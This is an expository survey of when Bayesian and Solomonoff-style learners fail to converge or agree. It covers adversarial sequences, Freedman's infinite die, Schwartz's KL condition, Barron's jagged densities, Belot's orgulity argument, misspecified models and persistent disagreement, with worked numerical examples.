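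Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, uses a small example of a delayed switch to show what this means for predictions. A learner has seen ten zeros and must predict the next digit. On a "natural" machine, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by endless ones. On a "gruesome" machine it is longer, and a learner that uses this machine may confidently expect a 1. The word "gruesome" refers to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds, which are green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, and which description seems simpler depends on which words the language treats as basic.

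Even with a natural machine, the universal prior gives some weight to delayed switches. Hutter and Muchnik calculate that a run of n − 1 zeros followed by a 1 has a prior probability of about 2^−K(n), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. A switch at a round number such as one billion therefore gets more probability than a switch at a typical number nearby. Learners with different machines will expect changes at different times.

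### The sequence that defeats a given predictor

No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, and no computable predictor can fully replace it. For any computable predictor, Putnam's argument constructs a sequence that a program can generate, but in which the predictor never gives the actual next digit a probability above one half. The predictor loses at least 0.69 nats at every step, so its total loss grows without limit. If it had given this sequence any positive weight w, its total loss could not have exceeded ln(1/w), so it must have given the sequence probability zero.

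Neth argues that two defenses of the universal prior conflict. Defenders answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that all universal priors eventually agree. They also say that we can approximate these priors, in reply to the objection that nobody can compute them. But each computable approximation gives probability zero to its own adversarial sequence, and another approximation may give that sequence positive probability. Absolute continuity can then fail, so agreement is no longer guaranteed.

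For example, one predictor might treat every digit as a fair coin toss, while another is certain that every digit will be 0. An endless run of zeros is an adversarial sequence for the first, which will always give the next 0 a probability of 0.5, and the second will always give it a probability of 1. We could avoid such cases by accepting only approximations that rule out the same things, but they would then miss the same patterns, and the universal prior was meant to miss no computable pattern.

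### Random sequences on which universal learners fail

The universal prior's forecasts converge to the truth with probability 1 on data from any computable process. For a fair coin, this doesn't guarantee that they converge on every sequence that is random in Martin-Löf's sense. The result of Huttegger and colleagues for random sequences doesn't settle whether they do, because it concerns computable learners and the universal prior is not computable.

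Hutter and Muchnik showed that at least some universal priors do not settle on a forecast of one half for some random sequence of fair coin flips. They build the sequence from a universal prior M. At step n, they write 0 if M gives the sequence so far, extended by 0, a probability of at most 2^−n, which is the fair coin's probability. Otherwise they write 1. M's probability for the sequence so far therefore never exceeds the fair coin's, which makes the sequence random. They then construct another hypothesis that predicts 0 with certainty whenever the sequence has a 0 followed by a 1. Giving this hypothesis extra weight in M produces a second universal prior, and at least one of the two priors never settles on one half.

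That left open whether a better choice of machine could avoid the failure. Lattimore and Hutter proved in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (2013) that every universal mixture fails on some random sequence. They point out that a mixture without these failures would have had a good claim to be the right one to use. Saarinen's *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025) extends Hutter and Muchnik's argument, and one of Lattimore and Hutter's, from the fair coin to a wider class of computable processes.

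Sterkenburg reports that for any two universal learners, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

These failures should not concern someone tossing a real coin, because the sequences on which a given universal prior fails have a combined probability of zero. Lattimore and Hutter also cite a proof that all universal priors converge on every sequence that passes a stricter set of randomness tests. The failures matter mainly because they remove one possible reason for preferring a particular machine.

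### Is independence from the machine worth anything in practice?

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that convergence will be fast in practice if the sequence isn't too complex. For a fixed computable sequence, the probabilities that the universal prior gives to wrong next digits add up to at most K × ln 2. Whether the machine matters then depends on the size of c compared with the amount of informative data. If a translator between two programming languages takes 10 kilobytes, the extra loss is at most about 55,000 nats. That is negligible for a learner that sees trillions of words, but the bound guarantees nothing for one that sees a few hundred digits.

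Solomonoff called the universal prior a "gold standard" that practical methods could approximate. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) applies this idea to current AI and notes that computable functions can approximate the prior increasingly well. This is true of the probabilities of whole records, but a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg proves that no procedure can approach all the forecasts steadily from below. A procedure can only produce estimates that eventually converge, and each new estimate may be worse than the last.

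Sterkenburg's main objection is that the advice to approximate the universal prior is nearly empty. For any computable prediction method, we can choose a reference machine and a limit on computing time that make the method count as an approximation. The theory also doesn't help us choose between approximations, since they all lose the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. Arguing that one machine is more natural than the others would be arguing for a particular inductive bias. I find this objection persuasive about the choice of prior, but it doesn't affect the ln(1/w) bound, which holds for any mixture, including computable ones.

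A real network also imitates the mixture imperfectly, and Li and Teng (2026) calculate in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* how much prediction error this can add. They consider a predictor whose expected log loss on data from the mixture is within η bits of the best possible. Its extra prediction error, averaged over processes according to their prior weights, is at most proportional to η. But on a single process of weight w, the extra error can be proportional to η/w, which is far worse than for an exact Bayesian learner, whose extra error grows only logarithmically in 1/w.

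Their proof uses a construction much like the delayed switch. Suppose a particular opening has a probability of one in a million under the mixture. A predictor could follow the mixture except along one continuation of that opening, where it makes 50–50 guesses for the next 10,000 steps. Its expected loss would rise by at most 0.01 bits. But if a process always produced that opening and continuation, the predictor would make all 10,000 guesses. Two networks could therefore have almost identical average losses and still disagree for thousands of steps in a rare situation.

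Li and Teng also show how the choice of training data can reduce this risk. If no process is more than C times as probable in use as it was in training, the total error is at most proportional to log C + Cη. Giving rare but important processes more weight in training reduces C. This supports deliberately adding examples of them, even synthetic ones.

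## Can a learner see unlimited data and still settle on the wrong answer?

The ln(1/w) bound applies only if the learner gives the true process a positive prior weight w, and many sensible learners don't. Learner A in the coin example gives no weight to a heads rate of exactly 0.7, but it still finds the right answer because it gives weight to the range of rates around 0.7. Statisticians call such a learner consistent, meaning that its posterior probability for every neighbourhood of the truth, however small, approaches 1 as data grow without limit.

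A learner whose prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the truth is sure to be consistent for coins and dice, but not in general. It can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still become certain of a distribution that its own data plainly contradict.

### Doob's theorem and its exceptions

In the late 1940s Joseph Doob proved that a Bayesian learner is consistent for almost every possible truth. The theorem assumes that observations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and that different values of the unknown parameter produce different distributions. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, it holds for any prior.

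Under the learner's own probabilities, its posterior for any hypothesis is a martingale, like the ratio in the Blackwell–Dubins proof, so it converges. Unlimited data determine the long-run frequency of every outcome, and therefore the parameter, so the limit is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false.

The weakness of "almost every" is that the set of exceptions is small only according to the learner's own prior. The learner would find the truth with probability 1 if the truth were drawn at random from that prior, but it may not be. Liang gives the example of a learner that is certain that a parameter equals 0. Doob's theorem applies to this learner because its prior gives 0 all the probability, yet if the parameter has any other value, the learner is wrong and never changes its mind. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) defends the theorem as an easy way to establish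 consistency in many ordinary models, but warns that with infinitely many unknowns there can be very many exceptions even when the prior seems well chosen.

The risk of settling on the wrong answer is much smaller with finitely many unknowns. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) state in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that, for smooth families of distributions, a learner is consistent at a parameter value exactly when its prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that value. Learners A and B are therefore consistent at every heads rate, and learner C only at rates up to 0.5.

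Smoothness matters even when only one parameter is unknown. *On Bayes Procedures* (Schwartz, 1965) describes a parameter θ that is at least 1 and less than 2. If θ is exactly 1, observations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For any larger θ, they are spread evenly between 0 and 2/θ, so the upper limit falls from nearly 2 towards 1 as θ rises. Suppose θ is actually 1 and the learner starts with a uniform prior. No observation ever exceeds 1, so of the values above 1, those near 2 fit best, and the learner's estimate converges to 2. Its predictions are still correct in the limit, because values close to 2 give almost the same distribution as θ = 1.

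### Freedman's infinite die

The errors are much worse in an example that David Freedman published in 1963. Diaconis and Freedman compare the problem to rolling a die with infinitely many faces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose someone tosses a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time, and reports how many tosses it takes to get the first heads. The reports follow the geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, where k has probability (1/4) × (3/4)^(k−1). The average report is 4, and a quarter of the reports are 1s. With parameter 3/4, the average would be about 1.33, and three quarters of the reports would be 1s.

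Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, which has parameter 1/4, but the posterior converges to the distribution with parameter 3/4. Kleijn (2016) explains in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* that the prior puts its weight on two sequences of hypotheses, one approaching the true distribution and the other approaching the wrong one.

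For each whole number m, let Tₘ be the true distribution restricted to numbers up to m, with the remaining probabilities scaled up to add up to 1, and let Wₘ be the wrong distribution changed in the same way. The prior gives each Wₘ a weight proportional to 2^(−m) and each Tₘ a weight proportional to e^(−3×2^m), which shrinks far faster. As m grows, Tₘ approaches the truth, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability.

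A report of 27 refutes every hypothesis with a cutoff below 27. The only hypotheses on the list that survive are those with cutoffs at or above the largest number reported so far. Since every whole number eventually appears, the data will refute each hypothesis on the list at some point.

After 1,000 reports, the largest is typically about 26. The data then favour a surviving Tₘ over a surviving Wₘ by a factor of about 3^2000, or 10^954, but the prior favours the surviving W hypotheses by about e^(3×2^26), which is more than 10^87,000,000. More data widen the gap, because doubling the number of reports doubles the exponent in the data's factor but also typically raises the largest report by two or three, which multiplies the exponent in the prior's factor by about five.

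With probability 1, the learner therefore becomes certain of the wrong distribution. It expects three quarters of the reports to be 1s and sees that only a quarter are, yet it grows more confident. If each Tₘ had the same prior weight as the matching Wₘ, the evidence would easily outweigh the prior and the learner would be consistent.

The learner fails because of how the prior treats large numbers. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, points out that a finite record contains information about only finitely many outcomes, while the learner must draw conclusions about all of them. A prior that builds in strong assumptions about how probable the very large numbers are can therefore lead to disastrously wrong conclusions. The failure is not specific to 3/4. If infinitely many outcomes have positive probability, then for any wrong distribution there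 is a prior that gives weight to every neighbourhood of the truth and still leads the learner to the wrong one.

### How common are such failures?

Some statisticians objected that nobody could construct Freedman's prior without already knowing the truth. Freedman answered in 1965 with a theorem about all pairs of a true distribution and a prior on the infinite die. He proved that the pairs for which the learner is consistent form a set of the first category, which means they are rare in the topological sense.

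A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that the set misses. A single point on a line is nowhere dense. A set is of the first category, or meagre, if a finite or infinite list of nowhere dense sets covers it. The fractions are of the first category because we can list them, although every interval contains some. Topologists call a property typical if the cases that lack it form a first-category set.

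The first step of the proof, as Kleijn describes it, uses a prior with finitely many hypotheses, only one of which, Q, allows every whole number. If the true process produces every whole number, the data rule out all the other hypotheses and the learner ends up certain of Q, however badly Q fits. There are priors like this arbitrarily close to any prior, because two distributions can count as close even if one excludes some very large number that the other allows.

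In a typical pair, the learner keeps becoming nearly certain of different answers rather than settling on a single wrong one. For every open region of distributions, the expected posterior probability of that region comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again.

Typical in this sense does not mean highly probable. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, note that the toss sequences whose long-run share of heads is exactly one half form a first-category set, which makes them atypical, yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. Freedman's theorem therefore gives no estimate of how often the priors statisticians would actually choose will fail. It does mean that giving weight to every neighbourhood does not by itself guarantee convergence to the truth.

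### An estimate that never settles

Diaconis and Freedman wanted an example that didn't look designed to fail, so they examined a prior that another statistician, Siddhartha Dalal, had proposed for practical use. The learner must find the centre θ of a set of measurements, each equal to θ plus a random error. The errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, but the learner doesn't know their distribution and must learn it too.

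The learner's prior for θ is a standard bell curve. For the error distribution, it uses a Dirichlet prior, a common prior over whole distributions. It builds this prior around the Cauchy curve, which has a single peak and very heavy tails. To make the errors symmetric, the learner averages each distribution with its mirror image. The true errors have a smooth, symmetric density with three peaks, the highest at zero, and they never exceed a fixed size.

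Suppose the true centre is 0. For some three-peaked densities, Diaconis and Freedman proved that after many measurements the learner's estimate is close to either some number γ or −γ, each with probability near one half. The estimate keeps swinging between the two and never approaches 0. The mean and median of the measurements, however, converge to 0.

The failure happens because the learner ends up treating the errors almost as if they followed the Cauchy curve, despite all the evidence about their true shape. A simplified case, in which every measurement is either +2 or −2 with equal probability, shows the effect. Under the Cauchy curve, the average log loss for a proposed centre θ is, apart from a constant,

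H(θ) = ½ ln(1 + (2 − θ)²) + ½ ln(1 + (2 + θ)²)

At the true centre this is ln 5, or 1.61. Its minimum is 1.39, at θ = ±√3 (about ±1.73). A centre near one cluster makes half the data very probable, and heavy tails make the other half only moderately improbable. After 100 measurements, split evenly between the clusters, the learner considers 1.73 about 5 billion times as well supported as 0.

The choice between 1.73 and −1.73 then depends on chance. Each extra +2 multiplies the odds for the positive centre by about 14, so a lead of only four measurements gives odds of about 38,000 to 1. The lead changes sides infinitely often, so the learner keeps switching from near-certainty about one centre to near-certainty about the other.

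Some critics replied that the Dirichlet prior gives probability 1 to distributions made up of separate points, so a smooth error density was never among its hypotheses. Diaconis and Freedman answered that the prior still gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that density. They added that a prior of this kind gives zero probability to each particular distribution, so after any failure a critic can always find a feature that separates the true distribution from those the prior favours.

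They argue that this learner is consistent if the true density rises to one peak and then falls. They also expect similar swings in large finite samples when a problem has many unknowns, although their theorem covers only the limit. Before using a prior, they advise inventing data sets, calculating the posteriors, and changing the prior if the conclusions look absurd. That check would have caught this failure if someone had tried three-peaked errors.

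### Consistency and agreement are equivalent

In the same paper, Diaconis and Freedman connect consistency to agreement between learners. Suppose that a parameter determines the distribution of independent observations, and that the correspondence is one-to-one and continuous in both directions, so that parameter values are close exactly when their distributions are close. Under these conditions, they prove in Theorem 3 that a learner is consistent at every parameter value if and only if every other learner with a prior over the same parameter is certain that the two learners' predictions will merge.

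"Merge" has a weaker meaning here than in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Theorem 3 requires only that the learners come to agree on the expected value of every bounded quantity that varies continuously with the future observations. For coin tosses, this amounts to weak merging, which learner A achieves with an observer who knows the heads rate.

To prove that consistency implies merging, suppose the first learner is consistent, so its predictions approach the truth whatever the truth is. By Doob's theorem, the second learner is certain that its own predictions will also approach the truth, so it is certain that the two learners' predictions will converge. To prove the converse, let the second learner be an observer who already knows the true parameter. Merging with that observer means finding the truth, so a learner that merges with every such observer is consistent everywhere.

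Two learners that are both consistent everywhere will therefore come to agree whatever the truth is, not just expect to agree. But if one learner has the cutoff prior and the other is consistent, the reports with parameter 1/4 will lead them to permanently different forecasts, even though both gave weight to every neighbourhood of the truth.

### Turning one die into many coins

Freedman also found priors that are consistent for every distribution on the infinite die. He called them tail-free. The simplest one sets the probabilities by breaking up a stick of length 1. The first piece is a random fraction of the stick, and its length is the probability of the number 1. The second piece is a random fraction of what remains, and its length is the probability of 2, and so on. The fractions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

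This works because it turns the die into a series of coins. The first fraction is the chance that a report is 1, the second is the chance that a report is 2 given that it is at least 2, and so on. Each fraction has its own independent prior, identical to learner A's prior for the coin, and the learner updates each one separately. A report of 27 counts as one more toss for each of the first 27 coins and has no effect on the others. It cannot wipe out everything the learner knew about how often 1 comes up, as it can under the cutoff prior.

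Learners with tail-free priors can still hold a wide range of opinions. A learner can choose almost any joint prior for the probabilities of the first thousand numbers, and break the stick independently only after that. Priors built this way can come arbitrarily close to any given prior and still be consistent everywhere, even though consistency is topologically rare by the earlier theorem.

Small changes to a tail-free prior can also undo its protection against inconsistency. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, found that a learner may become inconsistent if it mixes a tail-free prior with a positive weight on one particular distribution. Statisticians who follow Harold Jeffreys use a similar mixture when they test whether a specific hypothesis is true. Mixing infinitely many tail-free priors can cause the same problem.

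### Schwartz's condition

Lorraine Schwartz published a more general remedy in 1965, the same year as Freedman's theorem about typical pairs. It replaces ordinary closeness to the truth with closeness in KL divergence. A true distribution P₀ is in the KL support of a prior if, for every δ > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of distributions P with

KL(P₀‖P) < δ

Schwartz proved that the posterior concentrates on a neighbourhood of the truth if this condition holds and some statistical test can reliably distinguish the truth from everything outside that neighbourhood. The test guarantees that the total likelihood of the hypotheses outside the neighbourhood, relative to the truth, falls at least as fast as e^(−cn) for some positive c. The relative likelihood of a hypothesis within δ of the truth falls only about as fast as e^(−δn). If δ is smaller than c, the hypotheses close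 to the truth eventually dominate the posterior, however little prior weight they had. In the same way, growing evidence eventually outweighed learner B's fixed prior odds.

The cutoff prior fails Schwartz's condition. However large m is, Tₘ gives probability zero to some numbers that occur, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite.

Another of Schwartz's examples shows that the condition can fail even when no hypothesis makes the data impossible. The truth is a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A rival hypothesis with parameter θ is close to uniform but gives observations below θ an extremely low density, about e^(−1/θ). For θ = 0.01, only one observation in a hundred falls below 0.01, but each one adds 99 nats to the hypothesis's loss, so the average loss is about 1 nat per observation. Making θ smaller does not reduce this average, because the loss from each such observation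 grows in proportion as they become rarer. A learner whose prior falls off fast enough near θ = 0 never finds the truth, while one with a uniform prior does.

The success of the uniform prior also shows that KL support is sufficient but not necessary. In another case, from Kleijn, observations fall in an interval of known width but unknown position. Moving the interval even slightly makes some observations impossible, so no prior has KL support, yet the learner still finds the position.

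### Barron's jagged densities

KL support guarantees a fairly weak form of consistency. As data accumulate, the probability the learner assigns to any fixed interval converges to the true one, but its posterior may still concentrate on densities with quite the wrong shape. Andrew Barron found an example in 1988. Bariletto and Walker call it the only known case in which a learner with KL support fails to find the true density in Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two densities differ (*On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, 2025).

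The true distribution is again uniform between 0 and 1. Barron's prior gives half its weight to a family of smooth densities that includes the uniform density, but puts very little weight close to the uniform density. The other half goes to jagged densities. Each jagged density divides the range into 2N² equal intervals and equals 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest. The prior gives each N a total weight proportional to 1/N² and divides it equally among all the possible choices of intervals.

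After ten observations, a jagged density that covers all ten is 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as the true density to have produced them. When N is large, about one jagged density in 1,024 covers them all, so the two factors cancel. This happens at every sample size, because there are always finer jagged densities that happen to fit. The total support for the jagged densities therefore shrinks only about as fast as 1/n. The support for the smooth densities repeatedly falls below a multiple of e^(−2√n), because the prior gives so little weight to those near the truth. So the learner repeatedly becomes almost certain that the density is jagged.

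This failure is fairly harmless for agreement between learners. The average of the jagged densities is exactly uniform, and the learner still gets the probability of any fixed interval right in the limit, even though its explanation is wrong.

Bariletto and Walker argue that such a failure needs a prior fitted to the truth in advance. Suppose hypotheses whose likelihood is about e^(γn) times the true one repeatedly take a substantial share of the posterior. Under KL support, the total likelihood across the whole prior, relative to the truth, can neither grow nor shrink exponentially. The prior weight of those hypotheses must therefore be close to e^(−γn), to cancel their advantage. In Barron's example, γ is ln 2. They prove that any failure in Hellinger distance requires this kind of match if the model is bounded, which means roughly that the posterior doesn't concentrate on hypotheses with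 unlimited likelihood advantages. Since the match depends on the unknown true density, they conclude that it won't happen in any realistic problem.

The necessary condition is a theorem, but the claim that no realistic prior satisfies it is a judgement, though a plausible one, about how people choose priors. Barron's model is consistent at every density it contains except the uniform one, which suggests that a prior has to be closely tailored to a particular density to fail there.

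Their result doesn't apply to Freedman's infinite die or to the swinging estimate, because KL support fails in both. It also doesn't cover unbounded models. The reply that only a contrived prior could fail is therefore strong against Barron's example but weak against Diaconis and Freedman's, because a statistician had recommended the prior in that example for ordinary use. Anyone who relies on shared data to bring learners together should check for KL support at every truth they consider plausible, instead of assuming a broad prior is enough.

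### Must a Bayesian be overconfident?

Even an inconsistent learner is certain that it will find the truth, since Doob's theorem holds for every prior. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this is a defect in Bayesianism as an account of rationality, because it makes a kind of arrogance compulsory. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

For any hypothesis about an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, a Bayesian learner gives probability 1 to its posterior converging to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. The sequences on which this doesn't happen form the learner's failure set. Belot shows that for many learners and hypotheses the failure set is topologically typical, even though the learner gives it probability zero.

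For example, suppose the hypothesis is that the sequence contains only finitely many 1s. A learner gives probability one half to a fair coin producing every digit, and the other half to the coin stopping at some point, after which every digit is 0. Each later stopping point is half as probable as the one before. If a run of 0s is slightly longer than the whole record before it, the learner's probability for the hypothesis rises above 90%. The next 1 sends it back almost to zero. A sequence with infinitely many runs like this makes the learner keep changing its mind forever. Such sequences are typical in the topological sense, yet the learner is certain that it will not meet one. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) makes a similar criticism of Bayesian forecasting. Bayesian learners are certain that their stated probabilities will match the observed frequencies, but for every such learner,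 the two fail to match on typical sequences.

The philosopher Simon Huttegger questions whether topology has anything to do with rational confidence. A learner who believes a coin is fair is certain that the long-run share of heads will be one half, but such sequences are topologically rare. If confidence in a topologically rare outcome were always arrogant, it would be arrogant to believe that a coin is fair. This seems a serious problem for Belot's argument. Nielsen and Stewart have some sympathy with Huttegger and say that Belot's argument needs an account of when confidence should follow topological typicality.

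They also think many critics have answered the wrong argument. On their reading, Belot claims only that a rational learner should be allowed to give its failure set positive probability when that set is typical, not that it must. Bayesianism forbids this. The fair coin example does not refute this weaker claim.

Adam Elga replies by giving up countable additivity, an axiom about infinite lists of events that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem also depends on. Without it, a learner can update by Bayes' rule and still doubt that it will converge to the truth. Nielsen and Stewart extend the result by showing that any probabilities for finite records, such as those of a fair coin, can be extended to infinite sequences in a way that gives probability 1 to every topologically typical set, including every typical failure set.

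This permits the modesty that Belot wanted, but it can produce strange opinions. A learner could give every finite run of tosses the same probability as a fair coin would, and still give probability zero to a long-run share of heads of one half. It would also lose the general guarantee of convergence. In 2021 Michael Nielsen published a theorem with two conditions that he claimed identify exactly which learners without countable additivity still converge in a strong sense, in which the posterior approaches the truth at a common rate outside an event of arbitrarily small probability. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) constructs a learner that meets both conditions but does not converge in this sense. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and nobody has yet found a complete set.

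## How can two learners see the same evidence and disagree forever?

Two learners can disagree forever when each has only two hypotheses, and even when they forecast every observation identically. This doesn't require a prior as peculiar as Freedman's, which led a learner to the wrong distribution for a die with infinitely many sides.

### When neither learner can entertain the truth

Suppose a coin is fair. Learner J is sure its heads rate is either 0.3 or 0.9, and learner K is sure it is either 0.1 or 0.6. Each learner gives its two rates equal prior probability. This is misspecification, meaning the true process is not among the hypotheses a learner can consider.

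The expected extra log loss per toss from predicting with a heads rate q, when the coin is fair, is

KL(0.5‖q) = −½ ln(4q(1 − q))

| Learner | Heads rate | KL divergence per toss |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.3 | 0.087 |
| J | 0.9 | 0.511 |
| K | 0.1 | 0.511 |
| K | 0.6 | 0.020 |

After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the evidence favours 0.3 over 0.9 by (0.21/0.09)^50, or about 2.5 × 10^18. It favours 0.6 over 0.1 by (0.24/0.09)^50, or about 2 × 10^21. J becomes certain of 0.3 and K becomes certain of 0.6, so their forecasts for the next toss end up 0.3 apart and stay there.

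Robert Berk proved in 1966 that this is the general pattern for independent observations. According to *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009), he showed that under rather strong restrictions on the hypotheses, the posterior concentrates on those with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, among the ones the prior supports. When hypotheses tie, the theorem doesn't determine how the posterior divides between them. Learners D and E allowed only 0.3 and 0.7, which tied when the coin was fair, so their forecasts never settled.

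Learners with misspecified models can still agree. Any two learners who allow only J's pair of rates will become certain of 0.3, whatever positive weights they start with, even though 0.3 is wrong. J and K disagree because the nearest rate on J's list is different from the nearest rate on K's, so more tosses can't bring them to agree. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) notes that the influence of the prior shrinks as data accumulate, while the effect of a wrong model generally doesn't.

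The nearest hypothesis also depends on how a learner measures error. Suppose a coin's true heads rate is 0.1 and two learners both allow only 0.01 and 0.2. A learner using Bayes' rule scores hypotheses by log loss and will settle on 0.2, whose divergence from the truth is 0.037, compared with 0.144 for 0.01. A learner using squared error will settle on 0.01, which is 0.09 from the truth, while 0.2 is 0.10 away. Both would have found the true rate if they had allowed 0.1. Jewson reviews many methods that replace log loss in this way, often because log loss gives outliers too much influence.

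### Wrong hypotheses that still predict well

Shalizi extends Berk's result to observations that depend on one another. Each hypothesis has a value h, its long-run KL divergence from the truth per observation. Under seven assumptions, the posterior density at a hypothesis shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to the hypothesis's h minus the lowest h that the prior supports. The squared Hellinger distance between the learner's next forecast and the true one is eventually no greater than that lowest h.

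In Shalizi's main example, every hypothesis is wrong but the lowest value of h is zero. The data are equivalent to tossing a fair coin repeatedly and writing 0 for heads and 11 for tails, so runs of 1s always have even length. The learner considers only rules that predict the next digit from a fixed number of previous digits. No such rule is exactly right, because a run of 1s can be longer than the rule's memory, and the remembered digits then don't show whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. But longer memories bring h as close to zero as we like. The learner keeps moving to rules with longer memories, and its forecasts approach the true ones.

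Two learners in this position would come to agree about the next digit, although neither ever considered the truth. So if both learners can approximate the truth arbitrarily closely, that can be enough for short-run agreement. J and K can't, because the closest hypotheses on their lists diverge from the truth by 0.087 and 0.020, respectively.

Approximation is not enough if the prior gives too much weight to very flexible hypotheses. For any record, there is a hypothesis that the record will repeat forever. It fits the data perfectly until the next few observations refute it, and by then another such hypothesis fits the longer record. Shalizi's assumptions limit the weight on such hypotheses. These assumptions concern the true process as well as the prior, so a learner can't confirm them by inspecting its prior alone.

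### When Bayes' rule misses the best hypothesis

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found a fairly ordinary problem in which the posterior moves away from the nearest hypothesis. The learner fits a curve to points (x, y). Half of the points have x values spread evenly between −1 and 1 and y values that are pure noise around zero. The other half lie exactly at (0, 0). The learner considers polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and assumes the noise is equally large everywhere.

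A flat line at zero is the true average curve, has the lowest KL divergence of any hypothesis on the list, and starts with substantial prior weight. Yet in simulations of problems like this one, the learner gives more and more weight to complicated models as data accumulate, and it predicts poorly. The points at (0, 0) cause this failure, even though they lie exactly on the flat line. A learner that sees only the other points does very well.

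This happens because the learner forecasts with an average of its hypotheses, and the average can match the uneven noise even though no single hypothesis can. Averaging many wiggly curves that pass close to (0, 0) and spread out elsewhere gives a narrow forecast at x = 0 and wide forecasts away from it. The average therefore has a lower log loss than the flat line, even though it predicts the value of y badly.

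Grünwald and van Ommen repair the failure by raising each likelihood to a power below 1, called the learning rate, which makes the learner respond more cautiously to data. Their SafeBayes method tries several powers. For each, it adds up the expected log loss of predicting with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, and it keeps the power with the smallest total. Predictions that are good only because they average several hypotheses therefore don't improve the score. The method chose a power of about 0.4 in this example, and its predictions were good. Choosing the power by Bayes' rule didn't work.

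They demonstrated the failure by simulation, and say that how often it occurs with real data needs further study. The simulation still shows that two learners with the same hypotheses and data can reach different curves because one uses a learning rate of 1 and the other 0.4. A lower learning rate would not make J and K agree, because they would still reach 0.3 and 0.6, only more slowly.

### When learners dispute what the evidence means

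Two engineers, L and M, watch the lamp on a gas alarm to find out whether there is a leak. Neither knows how the alarm is wired, so a flash might indicate a leak or the absence of one. Let p be the long-run share of readings at which the lamp flashes. Each engineer has a probability density for p if there is a leak, f_leak(p), and another if there is none, f_safe(p).

The probability of a particular record with r flashes in n readings, given a leak, is

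∫ p^r (1 − p)^(n−r) f_leak(p) dp

As n grows, the factor p^r (1 − p)^(n−r) becomes a narrow spike around the observed share of flashes, ρ. The integral therefore approaches f_leak(ρ) multiplied by the area of the spike. The same area multiplies f_safe(ρ) if there is no leak, so it cancels from Bayes' rule. Writing π for prior probabilities, the posterior approaches

P(leak) = 1 / ( 1 + (π_safe / π_leak) × f_safe(ρ) / f_leak(ρ) )

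Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove this for any finite number of states and signals, provided the densities are continuous and never zero. In the coin examples, the strength of the evidence grew exponentially and eventually outweighed any fixed prior odds, but here even an infinite record multiplies the prior odds by only a finite ratio.

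Suppose L thinks the lamp has an 80% chance of flashing at more than half of readings if there is a leak, and a 20% chance if there isn't. M thinks the reverse. Both spread their belief evenly within each half of the range of possible flash rates, so for rates above one half, L's densities are 1.6 given a leak and 0.4 given no leak, while M's are 0.4 and 1.6. If the lamp flashes at 60% of readings, this evidence favours a leak by 4 to 1 under L's assumptions and no leak by 4 to 1 under M's. If both start with even priors, L ends with a probability of 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8 that there is a leak, and M ends with 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

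L and M agreed completely at first, and the shared data made them disagree. A single flash moves L to 0.65 and M to 0.35. A hundred readings with 60 flashes move them to about 0.79 and 0.21. Suppose one learner considers a claim at least as probable as another learner does. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove that evidence pushes their opinions further apart exactly when it counts for the claim by the first learner's likelihoods and against it by the second's. The paper also discusses a 1979 experiment in which people on both sides of the death penalty debate read the same conflicting studies, and each side became more convinced. Bayes' rule permits this if people disagree about which studies to trust, though psychologists called it irrational.

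L and M never disagree about the lamp itself. Each engineer's density for p is uniform when averaged over their even prior, so both make the same forecasts as learner A at every reading. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies to these forecasts, but it doesn't guarantee that the engineers will agree about the leak, because even an endless record of readings doesn't settle whether there is one.

### Small doubts about the evidence

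If both engineers knew exactly how often the lamp flashes with and without a leak, and the two rates differed, they would both learn the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that doubts about those rates, however small, can leave the engineers with more than a small disagreement.

Suppose L and M now agree on the wiring and both start with a 50% probability that there is a leak. A reading is correct if it is a flash when there is a leak, or no flash when there isn't. L is 99% sure that the share of correct readings is within 0.0025 of 0.75, and M is 99% sure that it is within 0.0025 of 0.76. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all shares from 0 to 1. After 100 readings, 75 of them flashes, both put the probability of a leak at about 99.9%.

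If the lamp is still flashing at 75% of readings after a million, L is even more certain, but M is back at 50%. M can now rule out a share within 0.0025 of 0.76, so only the 1% probability it gave to other shares can explain the readings. Within that 1%, M treats a share of 0.75 as equally probable with or without a leak. Before the first reading, each engineer was about 99% sure that it would learn the truth and the other would not.

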